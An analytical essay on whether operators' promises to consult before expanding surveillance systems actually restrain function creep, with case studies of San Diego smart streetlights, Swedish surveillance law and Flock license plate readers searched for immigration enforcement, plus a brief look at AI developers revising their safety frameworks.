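# Do promises to consult before expanding restrain function creep? Evidence from surveillance systems and deployed AI

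## What is function creep, and what does a promise to consult before expanding commit anyone to?

In December 2016 the San Diego city council approved a network of street lights with built-in cameras and sensors. Officials presented the network as a way to gather atmospheric data and study traffic, according to the local news outlet Voice of San Diego. From August 2018 police used the cameras' video to solve crimes, and by January 2020 they had requested it in more than 200 investigations, according to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020).

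Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to uses that differ in kind from those for which people accepted it. To calm worries about this, operators often make a scope pledge, a stated commitment to limit a system to certain uses, users or data. Many scope pledges still allow expansion. In a consultation pledge, the operator may expand the system but promises to consult a named party first, such as a council, an oversight board or the public.

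### A change in kind that looks like a change in degree

In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so the definition needs an account of the system's original purpose. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. A street light that counts cars does a different job from one that supplies evidence for a murder trial, even if the lens is the same. "Imperceptibly" means that the change is hard to see as it happens, because each step, such as another request for footage after a killing, adds only a little to the last. The change is contestable because it looks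 like more of the same, so nobody has had to argue for it, and people who notice the difference in kind have good grounds to object.

This dispute arose in San Diego. The City Attorney's Office pointed out that the 2016 ordinance named "public safety" as a purpose, alongside traffic control and parking. On that reading, the council had already accepted what the detectives were doing. Voice of San Diego reported that officials had never mentioned crime-fighting when they described the devices. Both accounts can be true, because "public safety" is broad enough to cover both an ambulance on its way to a crash and a homicide inquiry.

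Systems regularly acquire new uses, and people often call that innovation. Koops says function creep differs because nobody has sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation that calls for discussion. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of AI in American welfare offices, uses the term for expansion "without an explicit decision" and distinguishes it from drift, in which a system keeps its official purpose but increasingly serves one side of it.

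Under a strict reading of this definition, an expansion that a council has openly debated and voted through is no longer creep. Consultation would therefore eliminate function creep by definition, even where the system grew exactly as its operator wished. The wider sense, in which any spread to uses of a different kind counts whether or not anyone discussed it, is more useful for judging promises.

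In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz rejects the idea of a system straying from its purpose. Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and similar software to be repurposed, and that expansion is the "modus operandi" of such systems. Calling this creep flatters the operator, because the word implies that a system under control has slipped once. Kornweitz also argues that dominant interests get to say what the purpose was.

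The essay's main case is the World Food Programme, the United Nations agency that keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would accuse them of supplying data to American agencies and punish them. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the recipients' data. The system's activity had not changed, so Koops's definition does not cover the case, but the mere possibility of a new use had put people in danger.

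Kornweitz is persuasive that the original purpose is itself a choice, often loosely worded. A pledge to consult before expanding is only as clear as that choice. The argument is less persuasive as a claim that control over use is an illusion. In November 2019, according to a memorandum from the San Diego City Attorney's Office, Portland, Oregon, used the same street-light hardware and software as San Diego only as a planning tool and kept no video. The equipment was equally easy to repurpose in both cities, but they had made different decisions about it. And if expansion is the normal case, a pledge that only slows it is still useful.

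### Purpose limitation

Under the European data protection rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the European Union's advisory body on privacy, explains that the organisation must specify its purpose when it collects the data and that any later use must be compatible with that purpose. A different purpose may still be compatible, depending on how the two purposes relate, the context and what people could reasonably expect, the nature of the data, the effect on the people concerned, and the safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 kept the rule, and its text, as reproduced by the Carter Center, treats public-interest archiving, research and statistics as compatible from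 the start. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe the framework as permitting changes of purpose under narrow conditions rather than rigidly banning them. The rule may be weaker in practice than in wording. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, concluded that the principle still has a role in systems that profile people, but found few concrete guidelines for practitioners and too little enforcement.

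### Seven kinds of pledge, from weakest to strongest

Scope pledges differ mainly in who has the last word on expansion.

| Pledge | What the operator undertakes | Who can still expand the system, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | To state openly which uses it allows | The operator, by rewriting the policy |
| Notify | To tell a named party about a new use | The operator, by sending the notice |
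| Consult | To hear a named party before it starts | The operator, once it has listened |
| Consult and answer in public | To hear objections and publish its reasons for going ahead | The operator, if it is willing to defend the choice on the record |
| Obtain approval | To wait until another body agrees | The operator and that body together, or whoever can change what needs approval |
| Prohibit by law | To obey a statute that bars the use | The legislature, by amendment or exception, and sometimes a minister |
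| Make the use technically impossible | To build or run the system so that it cannot serve the use | Whoever can change the settings or replace the equipment |

In the first four, the operator decides, so a promise to consult commits it to a procedure but not to a particular result. It has to wait, listen and perhaps explain itself, and then it may do what it had planned. Consultation can still matter, because it gives opponents warning and time, and an operator that expects a hostile meeting may ask for less. But any restraint comes from what other people do with the opportunity, not from the promise itself.

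What an operator must do before expanding depends on how the promise is worded. In March 2019 the San Diego police issued an internal procedure for the street lights, which the San Diego City Attorney's Office attached to its report. Under it, future expansion of the lights and their capabilities into areas that the department recommended "should be preceded by community outreach" and by input on locations and their impact. This provision uses "should" rather than "must", and the procedure names no body to consult and doesn't require anyone to reply to the input or act on it. The trigger, meaning the event that obliges the operator to consult, is expansion into new areas. A new use of video from existing lights, which is how police use had begun, would not obviously count.

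The same document shows that a published policy can offer little protection when its author can replace it. To protect privacy, it barred automatic license plate readers (cameras that record passing plates and make them searchable) from the street lights. Five years later, the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* (2024) listed plate recognition among the lights' features.

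Koops's own remedy belongs with the public answer. As Kornweitz quotes him, operators should regularly assess their systems and, where creep has occurred, either argue why the change fits what the system is supposed to do or take steps to make it more acceptable. This forces operators to disclose the qualitative change, which under the definition goes unacknowledged in function creep, but it still leaves the judgement to them.

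An approval requirement bars expansion unless another body agrees. It is the first pledge on the scale that takes the decision away from the operator. San Diego adopted an ordinance in 2022 that requires community meetings, review by a privacy board and a city council vote for all new and existing surveillance technology, the trade magazine Cities Today reported. The approving body can also loosen such a rule, for instance by changing which technologies need approval. In July 2023, before the council had approved any technology under the ordinance, the city amended it to allow more time for compliance and to narrow the definition of surveillance technology, according to a police press release (City of San Diego, 2023).

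Statutes are harder to change, though the people who can change them often want the new use. Legislators have also long written exceptions into the limits. A 1974 Council of Europe resolution on public databases, which the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party recounts, let officials use data for a new purpose if the law explicitly permitted it, if a competent authority granted an exception, or if someone amended the database's rules. Since 2025, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, has listed purposes that automatically count as compatible with the original one. A minister may add to the list by regulations, within set public-interest objectives and subject to a vote in Parliament.

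Amendments can also benefit AI developers. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many providers already rely on this ground and that the new text would settle a legal dispute in their favour. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to decide its own position in February 2027.

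Courts can hold an operator to a statute. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes that when a city system is repurposed, judges examine its original legal basis, the nature of the new use and whether any statute authorises that use. It also proposes that they suspend the new use if safeguards are inadequate.

Many technical limits are settings that the operator can change. Portland kept no video because of how it ran its streetlights, and San Diego could have done the same by cutting its storage time from about five days to zero. Either city could later have reversed that choice. Missing hardware is harder to overcome, but the operator can buy it. San Diego's first cameras could not read license plates, and in 2023 the police proposed replacing them with equipment that could (Wray, 2023, *San Diego City Council backs the return of smart streetlights*).

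Some researchers want to build the limit into the data. Because licences and terms of use cannot stop anyone from feeding released data into any model they like, *Catch-Only-One* (2025) recodes the data so that only one designated model can use them properly. Even designers of technical limits may doubt that such limits are enough on their own. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity system for AI agents in China that would let the authorities trace an agent to its owner for judicial purposes. To keep tracing from becoming routine surveillance, it adds an independent overseer with enforcement power, public statistics, and periodic review with an expiry clause, a rule that ends an authority on a set date unless somebody renews it.

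The ranking is based on formal power over the decision and doesn't predict results. A department that fears a scandal may follow its own published policy for years, while a friendly council may approve every proposal it receives.

### Five results

What happened after a pledge can take one of five forms, which together make up the outcome scale.

- Expansion prevented: the new use never begins. Portland stored no street-light video, so its police had none to request.
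- Narrowed: the new use begins in a smaller form than the operator wanted. Police might ask to search footage for any offence, say, and a council might allow it for homicides alone.
- Delayed: the use goes ahead, but later. San Diego's council authorised street-light cameras in August 2023, almost three years after the city had switched the earlier ones off, as Wray reported.
- Reversed later: the use goes ahead and somebody then stops it. In November 2026 the same council voted 7–0 to suspend the city's plate readers, according to Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*.
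- Not restrained: the use goes ahead much as its backers wanted. American prescription databases began as tools for prescribers, and state laws then opened them to the police, as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts.

A rating on this scale applies only as of a particular date. San Diego's rating would have been "delayed" in August 2023 and would be "reversed later" in November 2026.

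### What the record leaves out

Most evidence about these promises comes from cases that went wrong. When police search a camera network for a purpose nobody had mentioned, reporters and researchers write about it. When a department considers the same search, checks its policy and drops the idea, they have nothing to report. Proposals that officials never drafted because the pledge made a refusal likely are even harder to see, since they leave no minutes, votes or search logs, yet they may be a pledge's greatest successes. Hidden expansions distort the record in the opposite direction, because an operator that breaks its word unnoticed looks like one that kept it. Nobody can therefore work out what share of pledges fail.

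Warnings of function creep are far easier to find than evidence that it happened. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of Covid-19 literature, found 30 works that raised function creep or mission creep, and described the discussion as "largely speculative". *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance*, which covers the pandemic's first year, found 264 reports with such warnings. Some journalists asked, for example, why Moscow planned to keep the tracking data from its quarantine app for a year. The question was fair, but such warnings are not evidence that data spread.

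Better evidence comes from places where the law requires operators to leave a record whatever happens, through council votes, annual reports or search logs, and from comparisons between operators with the same equipment. Even then, the cause can be uncertain. Portland is an example of prevention only if its police would otherwise have asked for the video, and the San Diego memorandum doesn't indicate whether they would have. San Diego's cameras were shut off in September 2020 because the mayor ordered it after a public backlash over privacy, and the outreach clause in the police procedure may have played no part.

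## Why do systems expand after someone has promised to ask first?

An operator can expand a system without the consultation it promised, even if it never decides to break the promise. Most of the reasons are ordinary and involve money, contracts and who decides whether a change counts as an expansion. They apply to honest operators as well as dishonest ones.

### How systems acquire new uses

A new use costs little once the system exists. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) illustrates this with an invented electorate that votes on putting police cameras on street lamps. One fifth of the voters want no cameras, one fifth want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and three fifths want cameras with both. In each of the last two groups, 30% object to the expense of installation. A proposal for the full system would therefore fail with 42% of the vote, while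 a proposal for plain cameras would pass with 56%. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition and archives to the cameras. This proposal passes with 60% because the government has already paid for installation.

Every voter in this example keeps the same view of surveillance throughout. The votes of those who wanted only plain cameras made the full system affordable. A promise to consult the public before adding face recognition would not have helped them, because by then most of the public favoured it.

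Volokh argues that experience, like equipment, makes expansion easier, because once a government has learned to run a modest scheme, fewer people fear that it will botch an ambitious one. With general-purpose AI, adding a new use can require almost nothing extra. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a police force can use the model that drafts its emails to summarise witness statements just by writing a prompt.

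The operator also usually decides whether a change counts as new. The operator may sincerely classify a change as routine if it looks like more of the same, as function creep does in Koops's definition. New York's 2020 police surveillance law requires a draft policy 90 days before the police use a new technology, but only an addendum when they enhance an old one. In 2023 the police described devices including a GPS tracker that sticks to moving cars as "enhancements" (City & State, 2023). The Legal Aid Society objected in its *POST Act Letter to OIG 2023* (2023) that filing new devices under old headings let the police start using them immediately.

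The city's inspector general for the police later reviewed five technologies, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). The inspector general agreed that four were enhancements or new uses of existing technology, but found that the fifth, a robot dog, should have had its own policy. The police had mostly chosen the right category, yet the public had no chance to comment beforehand, in large part because of how the law defined the trigger for public comment.

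Operators can also avoid the promised consultation by defining the original purpose broadly. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) notes that service providers have an economic incentive to specify purposes as broadly as possible. San Diego's "public safety" was one such broad purpose.

A system can expand through partners that use it for their own purposes. A city may promise that its police will not use a system for immigration enforcement, then share the data with a department that made no such promise. This allows indirect access, in which an agency with no access of its own uses the system through a partner that has it. In 2025, police in Berkeley, California, found that outside agencies had searched the city's license plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration and border agencies, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's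 *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The board, which oversees the city's police, argues that the vendor, Flock Safety, depends commercially on searches across jurisdictions because each customer's data makes the network more valuable to the others.

Vendors can add features by software update. A Flock contract published by Collin County (2025), in Texas, lets the company make any update it "deems necessary or useful" for, among other things, the "competitive strength" of its products. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company announced a tool for searching records in everyday language, which it was adding to products police already used. Flock Safety (2026) stressed in an email to Californian agencies that customers "own and control" their data, but owning the data doesn't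 give a city control over which search features Flock adds. The Berkeley board asked for a contract term requiring the city's written consent before Flock changes any feature that affects access, sharing or searches. Without such a term, the system can expand even if the police department fully complies with its own policy.

Crises change what people will accept. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces Swedish surveillance law from the early 1970s, when Sweden let its security service tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but could not safely send home. The law usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to citizens but called further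 exceptions "out of the question". A second inquiry, in 1989, also rejected wider powers. In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, Sweden adopted a much broader law. The government argued that this was no great departure because the old law already allowed something similar.

The limit held after the murder of a prime minister, so a crisis does not always break one. But the old exception gave the government a precedent once it wanted one. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of the 2003 article published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests that precedents persuade because some people infer from a rule's existence that the reasoning behind it is probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasoning.

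Sometimes a system expands because the technology changes while the rules stay the same. Naarttijärvi calls this "altered affordances", where an affordance is something a technology makes possible. In the 1960s, telephone metadata meant the numbers dialled from a landline. It now includes the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone, yet Swedish legislators reused the old assessment of its effect on privacy almost word for word. A promise to consult that covers a named type of data has the same weakness, because the data can become far more revealing without triggering the operator's duty to consult.

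Officials may also relax safeguards later. In what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback, the purpose of a power stays much the same while the conditions on it weaken, usually because officials argue that the conditions make it less effective. In 2008 Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained the right to collect data from cross-border cables. After a public outcry, the government barred the police from directing that collection. In 2013 the police gained the right to direct it, but they could not receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The agency would therefore have had to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack as soon as the police opened an investigation into it. In 2019 Sweden removed this limit and instead barred the police from using the intelligence within criminal investigations. Each change addressed a practical complaint, but together they removed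 much of the separation between the police and signals intelligence that had calmed the public in 2008.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar tendency in AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This is only a rough parallel, because developers also added 173 new commitments and the frameworks mostly concern testing rather than permitted uses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also acknowledges that some changes may reflect learning that the original commitments were badly calibrated.

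Safeguards can also tighten. In August 2026, after months of public anger, Flock announced new default limits on data storage and new review processes, though Security Management's *Clocking Flock* cautions that many depend on customers to enforce them.

### The commitment problem

An operator promises to consult when it needs something, such as a council's vote or the public's patience. Once the system is running, the operator has what it wanted, and it now gains by breaking the promise, since it can add a new use at little cost. This is a commitment problem, which economists have long studied in government policy. As Money and Banking's *Time consistency* explains, a promise alone isn't credible unless some institution or practice makes the party that made it worse off for breaking it.

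People who were promised consultation also lose bargaining power. The Berkeley board warned its council that the city's leverage "is highest before signing". Under the proposed contract, the city could leave early only if Flock went out of business or committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. Relins and Birks expect police forces that adopt general-purpose AI to find it similarly hard to withdraw, because they will have spent the money, staff will depend on the tools, and leaders will have publicly promised savings.

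The people in charge may also change. A police chief who gave an assurance may retire and be replaced by someone who never gave it. Volokh argues that being able to stop now doesn't mean "we" can stop later, because the people who decide later may be a different "we", with different preferences.

Operators do have reasons to keep their word. For example, a department that will need the council's approval again next year has a reputation to protect. That incentive is weaker where nobody can impose a penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, an AI developer that revised its safety policy in May 2025. Outside observers described the changes as weakening the policy, but no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

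Volokh's remedy is to block the later step before taking the earlier one, for instance through a constitutional right that courts enforce. This can also help people who want the modest system, because voters who fear face recognition can support cameras without it if they trust the limit to last.

### A model of one attempt

A simple model shows how these weaknesses combine. For a pledge to stop an expansion, four things have to happen: somebody recognises the change as one that the pledge covers (r), the operator consults before the new use begins (c), the consulted party objects (o), and the objection binds the operator (b). The chance of stopping the expansion is then

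r × c × o × b.

Each factor is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. The numbers below are invented.

| Design | r | c | o | b | Chance of stopping the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultation pledge | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 2% |
| Clear trigger and early consultation, no veto | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 5% |
| Binding veto, vague trigger | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 8% |
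| Binding veto, clear trigger and early consultation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 22% |

The ordinary pledge stops only about one expansion in fifty, even though none of its factors looks very low. A veto helps more than a clear trigger does, but it still achieves little if nobody brings changes to a vote. The share of expansions stopped can never exceed the smallest factor, so if the consulted party objects to only 30% of proposals, better procedures cannot stop more than 30%.

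Silent software updates and loosely worded purposes lower r, a crisis lowers o, and dependence on the system lowers b. A veto based on law also weakens if the law is loosened. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper by the builders of China's identity system for AI agents, acknowledges that requiring a legal order before anyone traces an agent's owner restrains the authorities only while the permitted grounds stay narrow.

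Real values would be hard to obtain, but Zhu's study gives some idea of how easily changes escape notice. Where AI developers published an account of revisions to their frameworks, a reader could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from that account. The share falls to 30% if a mention of the general class of commitment is counted as enough. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

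### Repeated attempts

An operator whose request to expand a system is refused can ask again. Suppose a limit has a 0.8 probability of surviving each attempt, far better than any design in the table. Its probability of surviving five attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and its probability of surviving ten is about 0.11. To have an even chance of surviving five attempts, it would need a probability of about 0.87 of surviving each one.

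This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, a firm refusal may discourage the next request, or a crisis may make it much harder to refuse. Sweden's limit held in 1988 and 1989 but fell in 2007.

The underlying problem is that opponents have to defeat every proposed expansion, because the operator needs only one approval. An expiry clause reverses this by making the operator win every renewal. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the authority has a 33% chance of surviving five.

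### What the model leaves out

The model counts only expansions that an operator proposes and a pledge then stops outright. It leaves out expansions that an operator never proposes because of the pledge, so it understates how much the pledge restrains the operator. The understatement is probably larger for binding pledges, because an operator has little reason to fear an objection it can overrule. If so, the true gap between non-binding and binding pledges is wider than the model's estimates of 2% and 22%.

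The model also understates restraint because it leaves out cases where consultation narrows an expansion without stopping it. Oakland, California, approved its Flock contract only after significant amendments, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, and the model would classify that as a failure to stop the expansion. But an operator that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants, so some of the apparent narrowing will not be real.

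The model also does not account for how criticism of one evasion can improve the next consultation. After the dispute over "enhancements", the New York police published a draft policy for gun scanners in the subway and opened a 45-day public comment period, City & State (2024) reported.

The model starts with a system already in place, so it omits the possibility that a pledge may be why people accepted the system. In Volokh's electorate, a promise to consult would reassure the voters who want only plain cameras. Without their votes, the cameras would have received 42% and failed. A weak pledge that wins them over can therefore lead to more surveillance than no pledge, even if it later stops the occasional expansion.

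## Have license plate readers stayed within the uses that communities were told about?

In many American towns, license plate readers have not stayed within the uses that communities were told about. Flock Safety markets its cameras mainly as a way for small towns to fight crimes such as carjacking and to find missing people. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police around the country were also searching the camera data on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Flock is the leading vendor, with more than 100,000 plate readers in the United States, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *What We Know* (Seets, 2026). Most of the evidence concerns Flock, partly because its system logs searches and outsiders can request the logs. Other vendors' systems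 may have stayed closer to their stated uses, or they may just be harder to examine.

### How a networked plate reader works

The camera photographs every passing car, and software turns each image into searchable text. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), explains that officers can search by plate, make and colour, or details such as a bumper sticker or a broken window. The software can reportedly also analyse patterns of movement and list the vehicles that visited a chosen place. With these features, police can go beyond finding a known car and find people they had no reason to look for. Councils may not know this when they vote. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, a Flock executive told the council that the system did not "create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". The council approved the contract at the same meeting,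 according to the ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group that accuses Flock of misleading councils.

The system then stores each sighting for a set period. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, though customers could choose another period. Storage lets police look up where a car went before anyone suspected its driver, so a longer period allows more uses. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, a city audit in Austin, Texas, found that the contract allowed longer storage than the council's cap.

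The system also checks each passing car's plate against hotlists of vehicles that police want to find, and alerts officers to any match. Many agencies use lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which sorts them into topics such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. An administrator picks the topics from a drop-down menu, so adding a new use can take one click.

Officers enter a reason when they search for past sightings. The reliability of that record therefore depends on the officer entering the reason accurately.

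Each agency can choose to let individual agencies search its cameras, or all agencies within a certain distance, in the state, or in the country. Checking a single box turns on the national option, which lets officers in distant states search the cameras without asking the agency. Lowe's and Home Depot also pass data from their cameras to police, and Keierleber's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* found that police searched the cameras of Texas school districts for immigration cases.

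Finally, the system records every search in an audit log. One version covers searches by the agency's own officers, and another covers outsiders' searches of its cameras. Both list the user, the agency, the time, the plate, the stated reason and the number of networks searched, but not what the search found. These logs can restrain users only if someone reads them, and Sedro-Woolley, Washington, told UWCHR that it had no audit records to release because it had never run the reports.

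### What the search logs show

404 Media used a log that anonymous researchers obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. The log listed searches that covered Danville's cameras between 1 June 2024 and 5 May 2025, according to NextShark's *ICE gained backdoor access to nationwide license plate camera network*. Police ran more than 4,000 of these searches, statewide or nationally, at the federal government's request, as an informal favour to federal officers, or with a potential immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock. Officers cited ICE under both President Biden and President Trump, but every search whose stated reason was "immigration" came after Trump took office in January 2025.

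The true national total was probably higher, because the log omits searches that didn't include Danville's cameras, as The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* points out. But 404 Media's count also includes searches with only a potential immigration focus, some of which may have concerned ordinary crimes.

Washington state law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. In 2025 the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) asked 48 agencies in the state for their logs and sharing settings, and received records from more than 30. At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol. Between May and August, the Border Patrol also searched the cameras of ten other agencies without their explicit authorisation. Local officers also ran searches for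 federal colleagues. In May 2025 a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office twice entered "ICE" as the reason for a search across 89 networks.

UWCHR could not establish how the Border Patrol had gained access to the ten agencies' data. The agencies may have turned on national sharing without realising that it included the Border Patrol, or Flock may have granted the access itself. In August 2025, Flock's chief executive acknowledged "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. In the same statement, *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025), he admitted that the company had given the public inaccurate information.

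Three of the Washington agencies had no documented searches by the Border Patrol or for immigration purposes. UWCHR observes that all three appeared to share data only within the state, but this is only weak evidence that narrow sharing protects drivers. The log for one of the three, Kittitas County, covered a single month, and UWCHR's table shows the county sharing with federal postal inspectors. Renton's sharing list included no agency outside Washington, yet the Border Patrol searched its cameras.

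More recent logs are harder to interpret because officers may now expect outsiders to read them. In August 2026 the advocacy groups S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF published *Flock Favors*, a study of police searches in New York State. *Flock Favors* documents explicit searches for ICE by police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga. Some officers had entered "Immigration (civil/administrative)" for drivers whom nobody suspected of a crime. The groups also believe that other agencies, including the State Police, hid immigration searches by giving vague reasons or none. They infer this from search patterns, but carelessness would leave similar gaps in the logs. Austin's audit found that more than 20% of searches lacked proper documentation or justification.

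Search logs also omit hotlist alerts, since an alert requires no search. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) describes an FBI list called "Immigration Violator" that only ICE can add to. It includes plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. When a listed car passes a camera, the local agency receives an alert and can decide whether to contact ICE or stop the car. EFF sent dozens of records requests to find out which agencies used the list, and 13 agencies had responded by June 2026. One was Sparks, Nevada, whose police publicly listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use while checking passing cars against ICE's list. Thirteen replies are too few to show how common this is, but Sparks shows that an agency's alert settings can contradict its published policy unnoticed.

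Police have also used the network for purposes that few towns would have discussed. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) found that, over ten months, more than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Some of the cameras belonged to the Village of Mount Prospect, Illinois, which had no sharing agreement with the sheriff and says its cameras never recorded the plate.

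### What happened in individual cities

In Pflugerville, a Texas city of about 68,000 people, police policy allowed only authorised staff and approved partner agencies to use license plate data, and only for active criminal investigations. A resident later requested the search records. Council member Jonathan Coffman said they showed that 459 outside organisations had run nearly 1.6 million searches that included the city's cameras in six months, FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reported. Flock's website listed only 78 organisations with access, and the public radio station KEDT (2026) reported that the police had formal sharing agreements with 83. Coffman said city staff had checked the settings and found that they were correctly set to block statewide and national sharing.

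A single search can cover thousands of networks and appears in the log of each, so the 1.6 million figure does not mean that police looked for Pflugerville's residents 1.6 million times. The searches were also not necessarily for forbidden purposes. The out-of-state agencies that reporters named account for at least 865 of them, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*, and many of the rest may have been routine police work. But the records do show that hundreds of agencies had access that the city had never agreed to give them.

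Pflugerville's council voted unanimously in August 2026 to end the contract, and the city covered its 28 cameras. This expansion is therefore rated "reversed later" on the outcome scale. Police in nearby Round Rock share data with even more agencies, some without written agreements, but their chief told reporters he had no plans to stop using the cameras unless the council intervened.

Police in Mountain View, California, were similarly surprised to discover that Flock had turned on a statewide search setting for 29 of the city's 30 cameras without telling them, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. More than 250 Californian agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut down all the cameras in February 2026. In both cities, officials did not know that outside access had expanded, so a promise to consult before expanding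 would not have prompted a consultation.

Chicago police used Flock's camera network although the city had no contract with the company. FOX 32 first reported this on 7 October, using audit logs (Kwon, 2026, *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract*). Two days later, it reported that police had made more than 23,000 searches in three months (Kwon, 2026, *Chicago mayor's office responds to questions over CPD's Flock database access*). The mayor's office, facing questions about undisclosed payments, spoke of "serious concerns". Hoodline, which picked up the story, reported that police gained access through a city agreement, without a council vote (Marquez, 2026, *Chicago Police Accessed Flock Camera Network Through a City Agreement*).

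*Chicago police propose new rules for Flock, license plate readers* (Kwon, 2026) reports that on 26 October the Chicago police proposed rules for plate readers and asked the public to comment. Police had already run thousands of searches before residents could comment on the rules, and as of that date the expansion had not been restrained.

Other places have narrowed access while keeping the cameras. After residents complained, police in Flagstaff, Arizona, withdrew from the state and national networks, kept sharing with two local agencies and cut storage from 30 days to 14, according to Michigan Public (2026). In Cleveland, outsiders searched the city's cameras about 2,000 times in one year for ICE and immigration-related purposes before the police cut off such access, Cleveland Scene reported. When the contract came up for renewal, the city council shortened it from a year to six months.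 It also barred Flock from giving the city's data to outsiders without a search warrant, ended the regional fusion center's access and required quarterly reports from the police, according to Signal Cleveland.

### Why state bans did not stop indirect access

Reason notes that Illinois prohibits its police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. The state also requires out-of-state agencies to promise in writing not to use the data for that purpose. Yet all 4,000 searches in 404 Media's study included cameras in Danville, Illinois.

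Suppose an ICE agent asks a sheriff's deputy in another state to find a car. The deputy starts a national search and types "investigation" as the reason. If an Illinois department has turned on national sharing, the search also returns sightings from its cameras. Nobody in Illinois receives a request, so nobody there can refuse. The deputy may not have broken any law in their own state, and ICE has never logged in to the system. If the Illinois department later checks its audit log, it will see only that a sheriff's office ran a search for an "investigation."

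The Illinois ban therefore depended on officers elsewhere to know the rule, follow it and describe their searches honestly. Rules against federal access are also weaker because local officers increasingly do federal work themselves. Under section 287(g) of US immigration law, ICE can deputise them to enforce immigration rules. By August 2026 ICE had cooperative agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told 404 Media that this had made many local debates about federal access feel outdated.

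Lawmakers had some warning in 2019, when the ACLU of Northern California described how ICE was using a plate reader system run by Motorola, a Flock competitor (Stanley, 2025, *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*).

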